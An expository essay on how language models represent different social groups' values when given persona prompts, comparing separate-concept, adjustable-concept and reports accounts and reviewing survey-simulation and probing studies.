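# How language models represent the values of different groups on request

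## The claim and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Because a model will continue almost any text, researchers can describe a person to it and then have it answer a survey question in the role of that person. The description is called a persona prompt. Pollsters are interested in this method because a model's answers cost a small fraction of what a survey costs.

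*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) prints two such prompts, both asking whether the government should increase, decrease or leave unchanged its spending to help people pay for health insurance when they can't pay for it all themselves. One prompt describes a 36-year-old white man who is moderate, churchgoing and a strong Republican. The other describes a 37-year-old white woman who is slightly liberal, does not attend church and is an independent leaning Democratic. Given the strong Republican's description, the model chose an increase, so a label does not determine every answer. Across many questions and many described people, though, labels have a large effect. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the profiles of real respondents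 to American surveys. The gap between simulated Democrats and simulated Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the gap between the real ones, depending on the model and the survey.

Nothing in the model changes between a Republican's answer and a Democrat's except the text in front of it. That raises a puzzle about what the model has learned. It might hold two value concepts, one for each party, each with its own verdicts on health insurance and everything else. Or it might hold one way of judging how good or bad things are, which the party label adjusts. A shopkeeper can keep one price list in dollars and another in euros, or a single list and an exchange rate, and the customer sees the same prices either way. (The model might also judge nothing and merely store facts about what each party's voters tell pollsters.)

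### How one model comes to speak for many people

Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a forum thread or a piece of code, and predicts what comes next. The developers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes some grasp of multiplication, and continuing a chess game takes the rules of chess. Similarly, representing people helps a model predict text by or about them. In one of the paper's examples, a base model completes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To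 write that, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. The characters a model learns to simulate in this way, whether real people, fictional people or other AI systems, are called its personas.

People who write web text also disagree with one another, and their documents usually don't state what they believe. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) studies how this affects a model, using an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it generate new ones. The new articles contradicted each other as the originals did, but most were internally consistent: 31% fitted an A author,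 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believed everything. The network had learned to infer the type of author because the later propositions in an article depend on it. A probe, a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations, recovered the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token (tokens are the units in which a model reads text). When Andreas started the network from the average internal state of A articles, it wrote A propositions 89% of the time.

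A setup with three kinds of author and a list of propositions is very different from internet text. Product reviews are closer, since reviewers really do disagree about whether a product is good. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted high or low ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that neuron at its maximum or minimum made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

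Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea as a formula. Let *c* be the text so far, *u* the next thing somebody writes, and *z* the unstated condition of the writer: emotions, beliefs, goals. Then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Read from right to left, the formula means picking a writer who is plausible given the text so far, then writing what that writer would write. It describes human text, and a base model approaches it only to the extent that its training text is representative and its training is complete. A persona prompt changes the factor *p(z | c)*, making some writers more likely and others less so, but it seldom narrows them down to one. Many people are 36, white and strongly Republican, so two runs from that description can produce two people who contradict each other.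 Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, because the experimenter has drawn two members of a large class. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point by likening a chat system more to an improviser than to an actor with a script. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far.

Andreas gives an example of one model supplying two different beliefs. Pat watches somebody drop a bowling ball and a leaf together in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt makes Pat a physicist, the model (a version of GPT-3) continues with Pat predicting that both will fall at the same rate. When the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration before, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then adds that Pat is wrong. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to hold, as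 a whole, a belief about any given proposition, and that the beliefs exist only for the individual people the model is simulating at the time.

Post-training is the phase that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one of the many personas the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is. The Assistant's own leanings make up the model's default perspective, the views it expresses when nobody has named a group.

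Kang and colleagues think post-training does more damage than that. In their formula, the writer's personality largely stops depending on the context, so the same assistant voice comes out whatever the prompt describes. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on human conversations. The post-trained versions gave much higher probability to their own output than to what people had written, while the base models treated the two about alike. The thesis *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* similarly reports that base models are better at steering to subjective judgments but follow instructions poorly, which makes them awkward to use. These results probably don't show that post-trained models ignore the group they are given. The largest model in Kang and colleagues' comparison had 24 billion parameters, and they tested conversation, not survey answers.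 GPT-6.1-Sol is post-trained, and it separated Democrats from Republicans more sharply than any other model that Bang and colleagues tried.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A model that can speak for many groups is pluralistic in one of at least three senses. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and their terms remain in use. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate all three senses with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work published up to mid-October 2026.

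Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. A model with this property responds with every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about the car-free streets, such a model would present the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping access as it is. This approach suits advice, but it can create false balance if someone defines the range of reasonable answers badly.

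A model has steerable pluralism if it can be made to reflect a particular perspective when asked. In Sorensen and colleagues' notation, the model *M* receives a query *x* and an attribute *a*, and its response *M(x, a)* must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. The attribute may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. For example, if a user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, its answer to a question about streets should follow from that priority and explain it coherently. Sorensen and colleagues argue that models should have this property because a model limited to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. They also warn that defining an attribute too broadly can lead to stereotypes.

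A model has distributional pluralism, relative to some population, if it is as likely to give each answer as the members of that population are. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers over many runs should match those proportions. Piloting a survey on a model requires this property, but someone has to choose the population first, and the right choice is not obvious for a general-purpose assistant.

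The puzzle of whether a model has one value concept or several concerns steerable pluralism, in which a model is given a named perspective and is supposed to return a judgment that matches it. When the perspective is a group's, steerable pluralism overlaps somewhat with distributional pluralism. An ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, but a group almost never does, because its members disagree. Researchers therefore often check whether a model has been steered to a group by comparing its answers with the group's response distribution, the share of members who chose each option. This applies the measure used for distributional pluralism to one group at a time.

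Testing steering against a whole population, rather than against each group, can hide a complete failure. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. Members of one choose option A with probability 0.8 and members of the other with probability 0.2, but the model swaps the two probabilities. Half of the simulated population still chooses A, which is the correct total, even though the model is badly wrong about both groups. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask whether each claim to pluralism refers to the preferences of an undivided population, a country or region, or a subgroup. They found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and whose preferences it referred to. Among these, the work on steerable pluralism concerned countries in seven cases, subgroups in nine, and an undivided population in none.

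The survey also defines steering as making a model's answer faithful to the stated perspective, so a change in the answer is not enough. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) describes two cases that fall short of this. When the experimenters asked a model to respond as someone from Turkey would to a question about free markets, it supported its answer by referring to surveys and the opinions of Turkish citizens. Most Turkish respondents had agreed that people are better off in a free market, but naming the country did not bring the model's answer closer to theirs. On another question, mentioning China changed the model's answer but did not make it more like the answers of people in China.

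### The argument for a single concept of human values

The claim that a model ends up with one concept of human values rests on a more general idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in any object makes no difference to things far away from it. AISafety.info's *what is the natural abstractions hypothesis* gives the example of a wheel. An atom-by-atom description would take more than 10<sup>26</sup> numbers, but a handful of them (its shape, how it rotates) determine how it interacts with the rest of the world. A learner with limited capacity predicts best by keeping that handful, so very different learners should arrive at much the same concepts. Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* offers the concept "tree" as evidence. Networks trained only to predict tend to have a neuron, or a simple direction in their internal activity, that responds to trees, across a fair variety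 of designs and datasets. Human values might be a similar concept, since they are a property of humans roughly as branching patterns are a property of trees, and they are useful for predicting human behaviour well. Wentworth put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple internal version of human values at about 70%. If they do, developers would not have to specify human values from scratch. They could find the concept inside the model and build a goal from it, or hope that further training on imperfect human feedback will use the concept because it is already there and fits the feedback well. Wentworth gave that last step only a 10–20% chance, and the whole path about 10%.

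The argument so far assumes that a model has a single concept of human values, and the ability to speak for many groups seems to cause trouble for that assumption. A developer who wants to point a model at human values needs one concept in it to point at. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, had one small model, GPT-4o-mini, answer 84 policy questions on behalf of twenty groups, formed by crossing five ideologies, from very liberal to very conservative, with two categories each of race and gender. If a model stores a separate set of values for each such group, "human values" could refer to any of them, or to the default perspective of the Assistant, and the argument gives no way to choose. The argument's own premise also raises this problem, because usefulness for prediction was supposed to give the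 model its one concept, yet it led Andreas's network to keep A authors apart from B authors. The hypothesis's sympathisers don't insist on a single concept either. AISafety.info considers any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, unlikely to be a natural abstraction, and allows that one human concept may correspond to a few distinct natural ones. More recently, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed a weaker thesis, that learners converge on the same concepts when their data and training pressures are alike, and it leaves open whether the concept "good" would survive a change in either.

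## Three accounts of what a model stores about groups' values

Let *x* be something a survey can ask about, such as more public spending on health insurance, and let *g* be a group. A model that answers well on behalf of *g* gives *x* a favourability rating close to the average rating from *g*'s members. (Members' ratings form a distribution, but the average is enough for most of what follows.) The model could arrive at its rating in at least three ways.

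On the separate-concepts account, the model stores a different function for each group, *f<sub>g</sub>(x)*, which takes a policy *x* and returns that group's evaluation. The functions for Republicans and Democrats share no computation, so where the two groups agree, the model has learned the same evaluation twice. On the adjustable-concept account, the model has a single function, *f(x, g)*, that takes the group as an input. Naming a different group changes that input but not the rest of the calculation. On the reports account, the model stores facts of the form "group *g* says *y* about *x*" and repeats them on request without evaluating *x* from any group's perspective, much as a historian can report that medieval theologians condemned lending at interest without considering whether it is wrong.

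The reports account differs from the other two in the kind of representation it attributes to the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation evaluative if it represents how favourable an object is to the model in its current context, and contrasts this with representing what the object is like. A model may represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. "Most Texans oppose it" describes a policy in the same sense that "cold" describes an ice cream.

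A model need not follow one account throughout. It might have a shared evaluation that the group label changes only on contested matters:

$$f(x, g) = m(x) + d(x, g)$$

Here *m(x)* is the verdict common to everyone, and *d(x, g)* is the group's departure from it. Nearly everyone thinks poisoning a well is wrong, so *d* is close to zero in that case. For abortion, *d* may be larger than *m*.

A model might also repeat reports where it has them and calculate where it doesn't. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, questioned four OpenAI models about the 2021 Czech parliamentary election in two ways. When asked for the result, GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 0.5 percentage points per party, so it had essentially remembered it. The researchers also gave the models the age, education, income, region and other details of 3,880 survey respondents,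 one at a time, had them estimate how each person voted, and added up the estimates. The best models missed by about 2.5 points per party. So a model can remember a fact about a population and also be able to approximate it from descriptions of people. The estimates may still depend on more detailed reports, since Neruda and colleagues point out that every Czech election produces thousands of articles linking voters' circumstances to their choices.

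*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) draws a related distinction between emulating a group, where the model answers as individual members and the researcher pools the answers, and estimating the group's distribution. A model could emulate a member by recalling a poll and picking answers at the published rates, which would be reporting rather than evaluating. The form of the request therefore doesn't reveal what the model has stored.

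### The speaker behind the text

All three accounts are compatible with the idea that a model infers who is speaking and continues the text accordingly. Andreas treats the speaker as someone with beliefs and desires, who forms an intention that fits them and puts it into words.

In this scheme, each speaker's desires are a complete weighting or ordering of possible future states of the world. The scheme doesn't specify whether the model stores an ordering for each kind of speaker or works one out from a few facts about the speaker. Andreas's experiment with the invented encyclopedia couldn't settle this because it had only three kinds of author, which a network can easily memorise.

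*Role-Play with Large Language Models* compares a chat system to an improviser and illustrates the comparison with a game of twenty questions. The system never settles on an object, so if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, a simulated widow's opinion on pensions may not exist until the subject comes up. This would not rule out the separate-concepts account, because a simulated widow's I-statements concern one person, and a model could store one evaluation for widows in general while improvising each individual widow. The paper takes no position on whether the system represents characters explicitly.

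### Why correct answers leave the question open

Suppose a model's answers match the survey for every group on every question, and we arrange them in a table with a row for each group and a column for each question. A supporter of the separate-concepts account can read each row as one group's evaluation. A supporter of the adjustable-concept account can define a single function *f(x, g)*, with the group as an input, that looks up row *g*, column *x*. A supporter of the reports account can read each cell as a fact about what a group says. Every cell is consistent with all three accounts, so the table gives no reason to reject any of them.

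Psychologists similarly argued in the 1970s over whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as abstract propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that very different representations can yield identical predictions about behaviour. A representation affects behaviour only through the process that reads it, so a theorist who changes the representation can usually change the process to compensate. Anderson described a deliberately brazen model that stores a chess position as overlapping grids of coloured dots, linked to strings of words, to show that the usual objections to mental pictures failed. In Anderson's view, parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, but psychologists could not establish which form was right without decisive physiological data. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories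 of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion and identified five fallacies in the argument, including the claim that behaviour cannot distinguish the models.

The dispute matters less for language models, because the equivalent of physiological data is available. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can record and alter its internal activity. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can add. It compares two small networks that draw visually identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other to copy the first one's output by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural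 networks.

The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry early on and reuses one pattern for both sides. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the final layer, on top of a patchwork of unrelated shapes. Changing one weight in the bred network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas changing any single weight in the copy produces a meaningless distortion. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in everything an observer sees but differ once someone intervenes. Two models could match on every opinion poll and still differ in this way, with one reusing a shared evaluation for all groups and the other holding a patchwork of unrelated ones.

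### 90,000 answers from 7,800 numbers

Any table can be rewritten as a function, so the adjustable-concept account looks empty unless it also requires the function to be small.

Take sixty groups and 1,500 questions, about the size of OpinionQA, the benchmark of American survey questions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The full table has 60 × 1,500 = 90,000 entries. Now describe each group by five numbers and each question by five numbers, and obtain the group's answer by multiplying them in pairs and adding up:

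$$f(x, g) = u_{g1}v_{x1} + u_{g2}v_{x2} + u_{g3}v_{x3} + u_{g4}v_{x4} + u_{g5}v_{x5}$$

Storing five numbers for each of the 60 groups and each of the 1,500 questions takes 300 + 7,500 = 7,800 numbers, less than a tenth as many as in the table.

An invented example with two numbers instead of five shows how the products work. A group's numbers measure its economic conservatism and its religiosity, and a positive answer means approval. One group has (0.8, 0.5) and another has (−0.6, 0.5). A tax cut has (0.9, 0.1), because opinions about it depend mostly on economics. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives answers of 0.77 and −0.49, so the groups disagree. School prayer has (0.2, 0.9), which gives 0.61 and 0.33, so both groups approve. A fitting procedure can find the numbers that best reproduce the groups' answers without anyone choosing in advance what they mean, and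 the numbers it finds may not match any trait we have a name for.

With sixty numbers for each group and each question, the formula can reproduce any table of this size perfectly, but it then needs 93,600 numbers and saves no space. Whether five are enough depends on how people's opinions are related. A few numbers can capture most of the differences between groups if opinions on guns, taxes and immigration tend to go together, but not if every group has its own unrelated view of every question.

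*AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) describes a system with the compact form built in. It gives each survey respondent, question and survey period its own list of numbers. The respondents' lists start out random, and training on the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, adjusts them until people with similar patterns of belief have similar lists. A general language model isn't designed this way, so researchers have to test whether it has learned anything similar.

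To cover a sixty-first group, a full table needs 1,500 more cells, while the compact form needs only the group's five numbers. Five answers to suitably different questions give five equations in those five unknowns, and the solution predicts the other 1,495 answers. Real answers are noisy, so in practice one would want more than five. A language model might not need any answers if it can work out the five numbers from a description of the group.

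Combinations of labels work in a similar way. Suppose a model stores one list of numbers for how young people differ from the general population and another for how Catholics do. If its list for young Catholics is the sum of those two, their predicted answers differ from the general population's by the sum of the two groups' differences. The model can then answer for young Catholic farmers with doctorates even if it has read nothing written by any.

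A sum of separate effects misses interactions. If a college education moves Democrats one way on some issue and Republicans the other way, no single education effect fits both. The formula also misses views peculiar to one group. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, but five numbers for general traits like religiosity would probably place them near other devout Christians, who accept transfusions. These errors are systematic, because the formula pulls unusual groups towards what their general profile suggests. A model with separate stores should make more haphazard errors, concentrated on groups it has read little about.

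### Which form training favours

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks learn compact representations like this on their own. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on strings of symbols that five hidden processes produced together. Each symbol encoded one output from every process, but nothing in the data marked it as a combination. A network can track the five processes jointly, by representing every combination of their states, or separately. Joint tracking takes 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 dimensions, because the dimensions multiply. They only add up when the processes are tracked separately, which the paper calls a factored representation, so the total is 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, although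 it had room for many more.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are random, and this uncertainty links the five processes in a way that the factored form cannot represent. The networks still learned the factored form within a few hundred training steps, at some loss of accuracy. When the noise was heavy, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of that accuracy.

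If the attributes of a speaker behave like those processes, a language model should first learn what "Catholic" and "young" each contribute. It should learn how young Catholics differ from the sum of the two only if it has plenty of text about them. This favours the adjustable-concept account, but only by analogy, because the networks in these experiments were tiny and their data came from separable parts.

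Kumar and colleagues suspect the opposite, that conventional training tends to fracture a concept into redundant pieces. They give an example from GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals instead of 9 in all three trials. The kind of object shouldn't affect the sum. Later models make such mistakes less readily, but Kumar and colleagues' skull example shows that a fractured representation can still produce flawless output. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) makes the same prediction for most current learning algorithms, on the grounds that unified solutions are rare among all the solutions to a problem.

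I don't think the skull example is strong evidence about language models, because it comes from networks that each learned a single picture. Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol, which is closer to what language models do. The two findings are also compatible. A model could store a speaker's age, religion and party in separate dimensions and still use them through one set of circuits for questions about taxes and an unrelated set for questions about abortion.

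### Tests that could tell the accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions once researchers go beyond the table of known answers.

| Test | Separate concepts | Adjustable concept | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a group or combination absent from training | Falls back on the default perspective or a similar group | Roughly right, with peculiarities smoothed away | Right only where text describes the group or its parts |
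| Train a probe on what one perspective favours and use it under another | Works only as far as the two agree | Works even where they disagree | Works only as far as the two agree |
| Change one internal state | Moves one group's judgements | Moves many judgements together, under any group | Moves one answer |
| Check judgements that no group disputes | May drift, mostly for obscure groups | Stay fixed | Stay fixed if the default perspective fills the gaps |

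The test on new groups needs a baseline prediction that ignores the group, such as the average answer of all the other groups to the same question. Groups agree about a great deal, so this baseline is often close, and a model that can't beat it has shown no knowledge specific to the group. It is also hard to be sure that a combination of labels never occurred in a training set the size of the internet. Neruda and colleagues suggest giving a model two profiles that differ in a single trait, including profiles that no survey contains. This shows how the model responds to the trait, but without real people's answers for comparison, it can't show that the response is right.

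A probe trained on the default perspective's preferences may also predict a conservative's preferences fairly well only because the two perspectives like many of the same things. Gilg and colleagues, who ran this test on personas, therefore compare the probe with a simpler predictor that uses the default perspective's preferences as its predictions. If the perspectives share an evaluation, the probe should beat that predictor, most clearly for a perspective whose preferences run opposite to the default. A probe might also detect only that the model is about to answer "yes". Rewording half the questions so that approval means "no" would reveal this.

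A successful probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) treats being readable and being used as separate properties. A model's activations may accurately reveal each group's opinions without placing groups that answer alike near each other. Even if the activations do have this arrangement, it may have little influence on the model's answers. The compact form implies such an arrangement, because groups with similar numbers give similar answers, but a collection of separate stores could happen to have it too.

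Activation steering tests whether a model uses the stored information when it answers. Researchers change the model's internal activations along a chosen direction and see how its output changes. Under the adjustable-concept account, raising one of a group's five numbers should shift hundreds of answers, each in proportion to the question's own number. Steering along an approval direction found while the model speaks for one group should also raise approval when it speaks for another. Under the separate-concepts account, this should not raise approval for the second group, and under the reports account, there are only individual facts to alter. Because any large disturbance changes what a model writes, researchers also need to test random directions of the same size for comparison.

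Uncontested judgements help distinguish the accounts mainly when the group is obscure. A model with a shared evaluation *m(x)* will say that members of a small sect condemn poisoning a well, even if it has read almost nothing about the sect. A model with separate stores must have learned that verdict from text about the sect, which may not exist. The reports account is harder to test this way. Pollsters don't ask about poisoning wells, so a model that only repeats reports has nothing to repeat and may give the default perspective's answer, which happens to be correct. A model that fits a mixture of the accounts could also pass a test on one kind of question and fail it on another, so each test needs both contested and uncontested questions, including some that pollsters ask every year and some they have never asked.

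## How a request sets the group's perspective

A researcher who wants a group's view from a model usually adds text to the question. (The alternatives are to fine-tune the model on survey answers or to steer its internal activations while it runs.) With the extra text in place, the model computes

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{description})$$

which is the probability of each answer given both the question and the description. Statisticians call this conditioning on the description. Leaving the description out gives *p(answer | question)*, the default perspective.

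The formula conditions on a piece of text, and many texts can refer to the same group. "A Hispanic woman" and "Ms. Garcia" describe much the same people, but the phrases appear in different kinds of documents, so a model may continue them differently. Whichever account of the model's stored values is right, the model must first infer from the wording which group the researcher means, and it can get this wrong even if it represents the group's values accurately.

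### From a bare label to a list of answers

The shortest request is a label, as in "You are a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S." Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from 47 papers for *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. Thirty of the papers addressed the model directly in this way, and another 14 used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and asked how she would answer. Some prompts gave the same facts in database style, describing a person of race "Hispanic" and gender "female".

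A name can imply the group. If the prompt describes "a person named Ms. Garcia", the model has to infer her ethnicity from the surname and her gender from the title. The model may infer a different group from the one intended. When Lutz and colleagues used the surname Jeanbaptiste to suggest a Black American, one model described a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris. The language of a question can also suggest a country.

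In the interview format, the prompt is a transcript. The interviewer asks whether the interviewee is White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the interviewee says "I consider myself to be Hispanic." Further questions and answers state the interviewee's gender and country of residence. The interviewer's last question comes from the survey, and the model writes the interviewee's answer.

A full demographic profile lists everything the survey recorded about one respondent. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) uses 15 fields. Its invented example is a Black woman aged 30–49 from a Midwestern city, a married college graduate who works full-time, has a household income of $50,000–75,000 and never attends religious services. *Anamnesis* (2026) describes a system that replaces the list with a life story. A model writes backstories of several paragraphs in response to interview questions. A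 model then answers multiple-choice questions about each narrator's demographics. Researchers can then draw a sample of backstories whose mix of ages, races and parties matches a real population.

The prompt can also include a person's earlier answers. Wang and colleagues add eight to the profile. The woman in their example said that she has a savings account and that the federal government should provide an adequate standard of living. The model must then predict whether she would rate the economy as excellent, good, only fair or poor. To represent a group, a prompt can similarly include answers from several of its members. For example, it might describe a poll of Catholic voters in Ohio, give three questions, each answered by a different voter, and end with a fourth for the model to answer.

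A person's earlier answers can narrow down who is speaking further than a label does. Suppose a description fits two kinds of people equally well, and they support more aid to the poor with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Given only the description, the model should predict support with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Suppose the prompt then adds that this person wants the government to provide medical care, which 80% of the first kind want and 20% of the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person is of the first kind rises to 0.8, and the predicted probability of support rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. This is a better prediction for this person, though 0.6 is still correct for the group as a whole.

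### How much the wording matters

Lutz and colleagues combined three formats (direct address, third person and interview) with three ways of signalling the group (a label, database-style fields and a name). They tested the nine combinations, in two phrasings each, on five models with downloadable weights and between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, each combining one of five races or ethnicities with one of three genders. They also answered 100 questions from OpinionQA for eight of the groups, because OpinionQA has no separate results for Middle Eastern or nonbinary respondents.

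To detect stereotyping in the self-descriptions, Lutz and colleagues counted the words a model used significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. They also measured how much the self-descriptions varied within each group. Nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas scored worst on these measures. Names and the interview format reduced the number of distinctive words in all five models. How the prompt indicated the group could also change the language of the reply. When the prompt used a label to ask OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English, although the whole prompt was. All of them were in English when the prompt used a Hispanic surname or the interview format instead.

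Lutz and colleagues use these measures on the assumption that self-descriptions shouldn't differ much by race and gender, citing how little evidence there is that real ones do. But real groups do differ in their survey answers, and a good simulation should reproduce those differences. The interview format made four of the five models modestly more accurate on the surveys. For OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate, the average distance from the real response distributions fell from 0.14 with a direct label to 0.12 in an interview. A perfect match would score 0, and random answers score 0.25. Names brought one model closer to the real survey answers, moved another further away and made no clear difference to the other three.

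The groups that fared worst were also different on the survey questions, where the models matched White respondents least well and Black respondents best. The poor results for nonbinary and Middle Eastern personas are therefore about how models portray these groups, and nobody has used these data to show whether the models also get the groups' opinions wrong.

Answers from two of the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, were no closer to the survey results than random answers. In 88% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999. It was fairly good at picking the option that most of the group had chosen, so the label did give it some information about the group, but it answered as though the group were unanimous.

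### Who people are and what they have already said

A model can predict a person's opinions more accurately when the request includes some of their other opinions as well as their demographics. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, gave a version of GPT-3 different amounts of information about survey respondents. With no such information, it picked a person's exact answer 43% of the time. Demographics and political ideology raised this to 47%, and adding as many as 16 of the person's earlier opinions raised it to 51%. Accuracy was highest, at 54%, when the earlier opinions were limited to the eight most relevant to the question.

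Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, made the comparison on a wider range of subjects. They took 5,775 users of the website Debate.org, gave nine small open-weight models each user's older stances, and had the models predict whether the user agreed with propositions from later debates. The models scored 50.5 with no information about the user, which is close to guessing. They scored 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with earlier stances and 57.8 with both. (The score is macro F1, which weights "agree" and "disagree" equally and has a maximum of 100.)

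The results differ widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On religion, demographics raised the score from 50.0 to 63.1, slightly more than earlier stances did. On sports, demographics added only 2 points, while earlier stances added 6. Malone and colleagues conclude that beliefs about religion and politics are more closely tied to social identity, while tastes in sports or entertainment depend more on personal experience. However, their demographic profiles also include political and religious ideology, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of stated belief. In their sample prompt, the model has to predict whether a user thinks a God is needed to explain the universe, and the profile already says that he is agnostic.

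More information about a person doesn't always help. Most of Malone and colleagues' models did worse on users with more than 50 earlier stances. Richer material, such as interviews, may be more useful. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a project that simulated over 1,000 people from transcripts of interviews with them. The project reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey.

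Wang and colleagues separate two goals that these experiments combine: predicting individuals and comparing groups. They tested eleven open-weight models on a Pew survey about economic inequality and an international survey about national identity, using only American respondents. Once a model had eight of a person's answers, adding a 15-field profile of the person reduced its error on individual answers by only 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the other. The profile mattered much more for group differences. In the Pew data, the median model reproduced 22.6% of the differences between groups from earlier answers alone, 40% from the profile alone, and 41.8% from both.

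They also gave the models each respondent's eight earlier answers together with a stranger's profile. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those with incomes of $30,000–50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. When the researchers grouped the simulated answers by the income shown in the prompt, the median model's gap was 51 points. When they grouped the same answers by the respondents' actual incomes, the gap was 2 points. The models mostly followed the income in the profile, even though the earlier answers came from someone else.

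A statistical model that Wang and colleagues fitted to real survey answers also followed the swapped labels, but less completely. When the researchers sorted its answers by the respondents' true characteristics, it still reproduced 27% of the Pew differences, compared with 12% for the median language model, so it drew more information from the earlier answers than the language models did. This is some evidence against the idea that a model places a group on a few underlying scales and can do so equally well from a label or a handful of opinions. The label has a more direct influence, at least in these models, which had no more than 72 billion parameters.

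### Why a label should sometimes change little

Whether a small response to a label is a failure of steering depends on how much the label tells us about real people. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, studied ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They used regression to calculate how much of the variance in the ratings the raters' characteristics could explain. The figure was under 10% in nine of the datasets and 10.6% in the other. By contrast, voters' characteristics, which included political attitudes as well as demographics, explained 72% of the variance in votes in the 2012 American presidential election.

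The percentages are low because members of the same group disagree with one another. For example, a policy might have the support of 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25 = 4% of the variance, even though the groups are 20 points apart and have opposite majorities.

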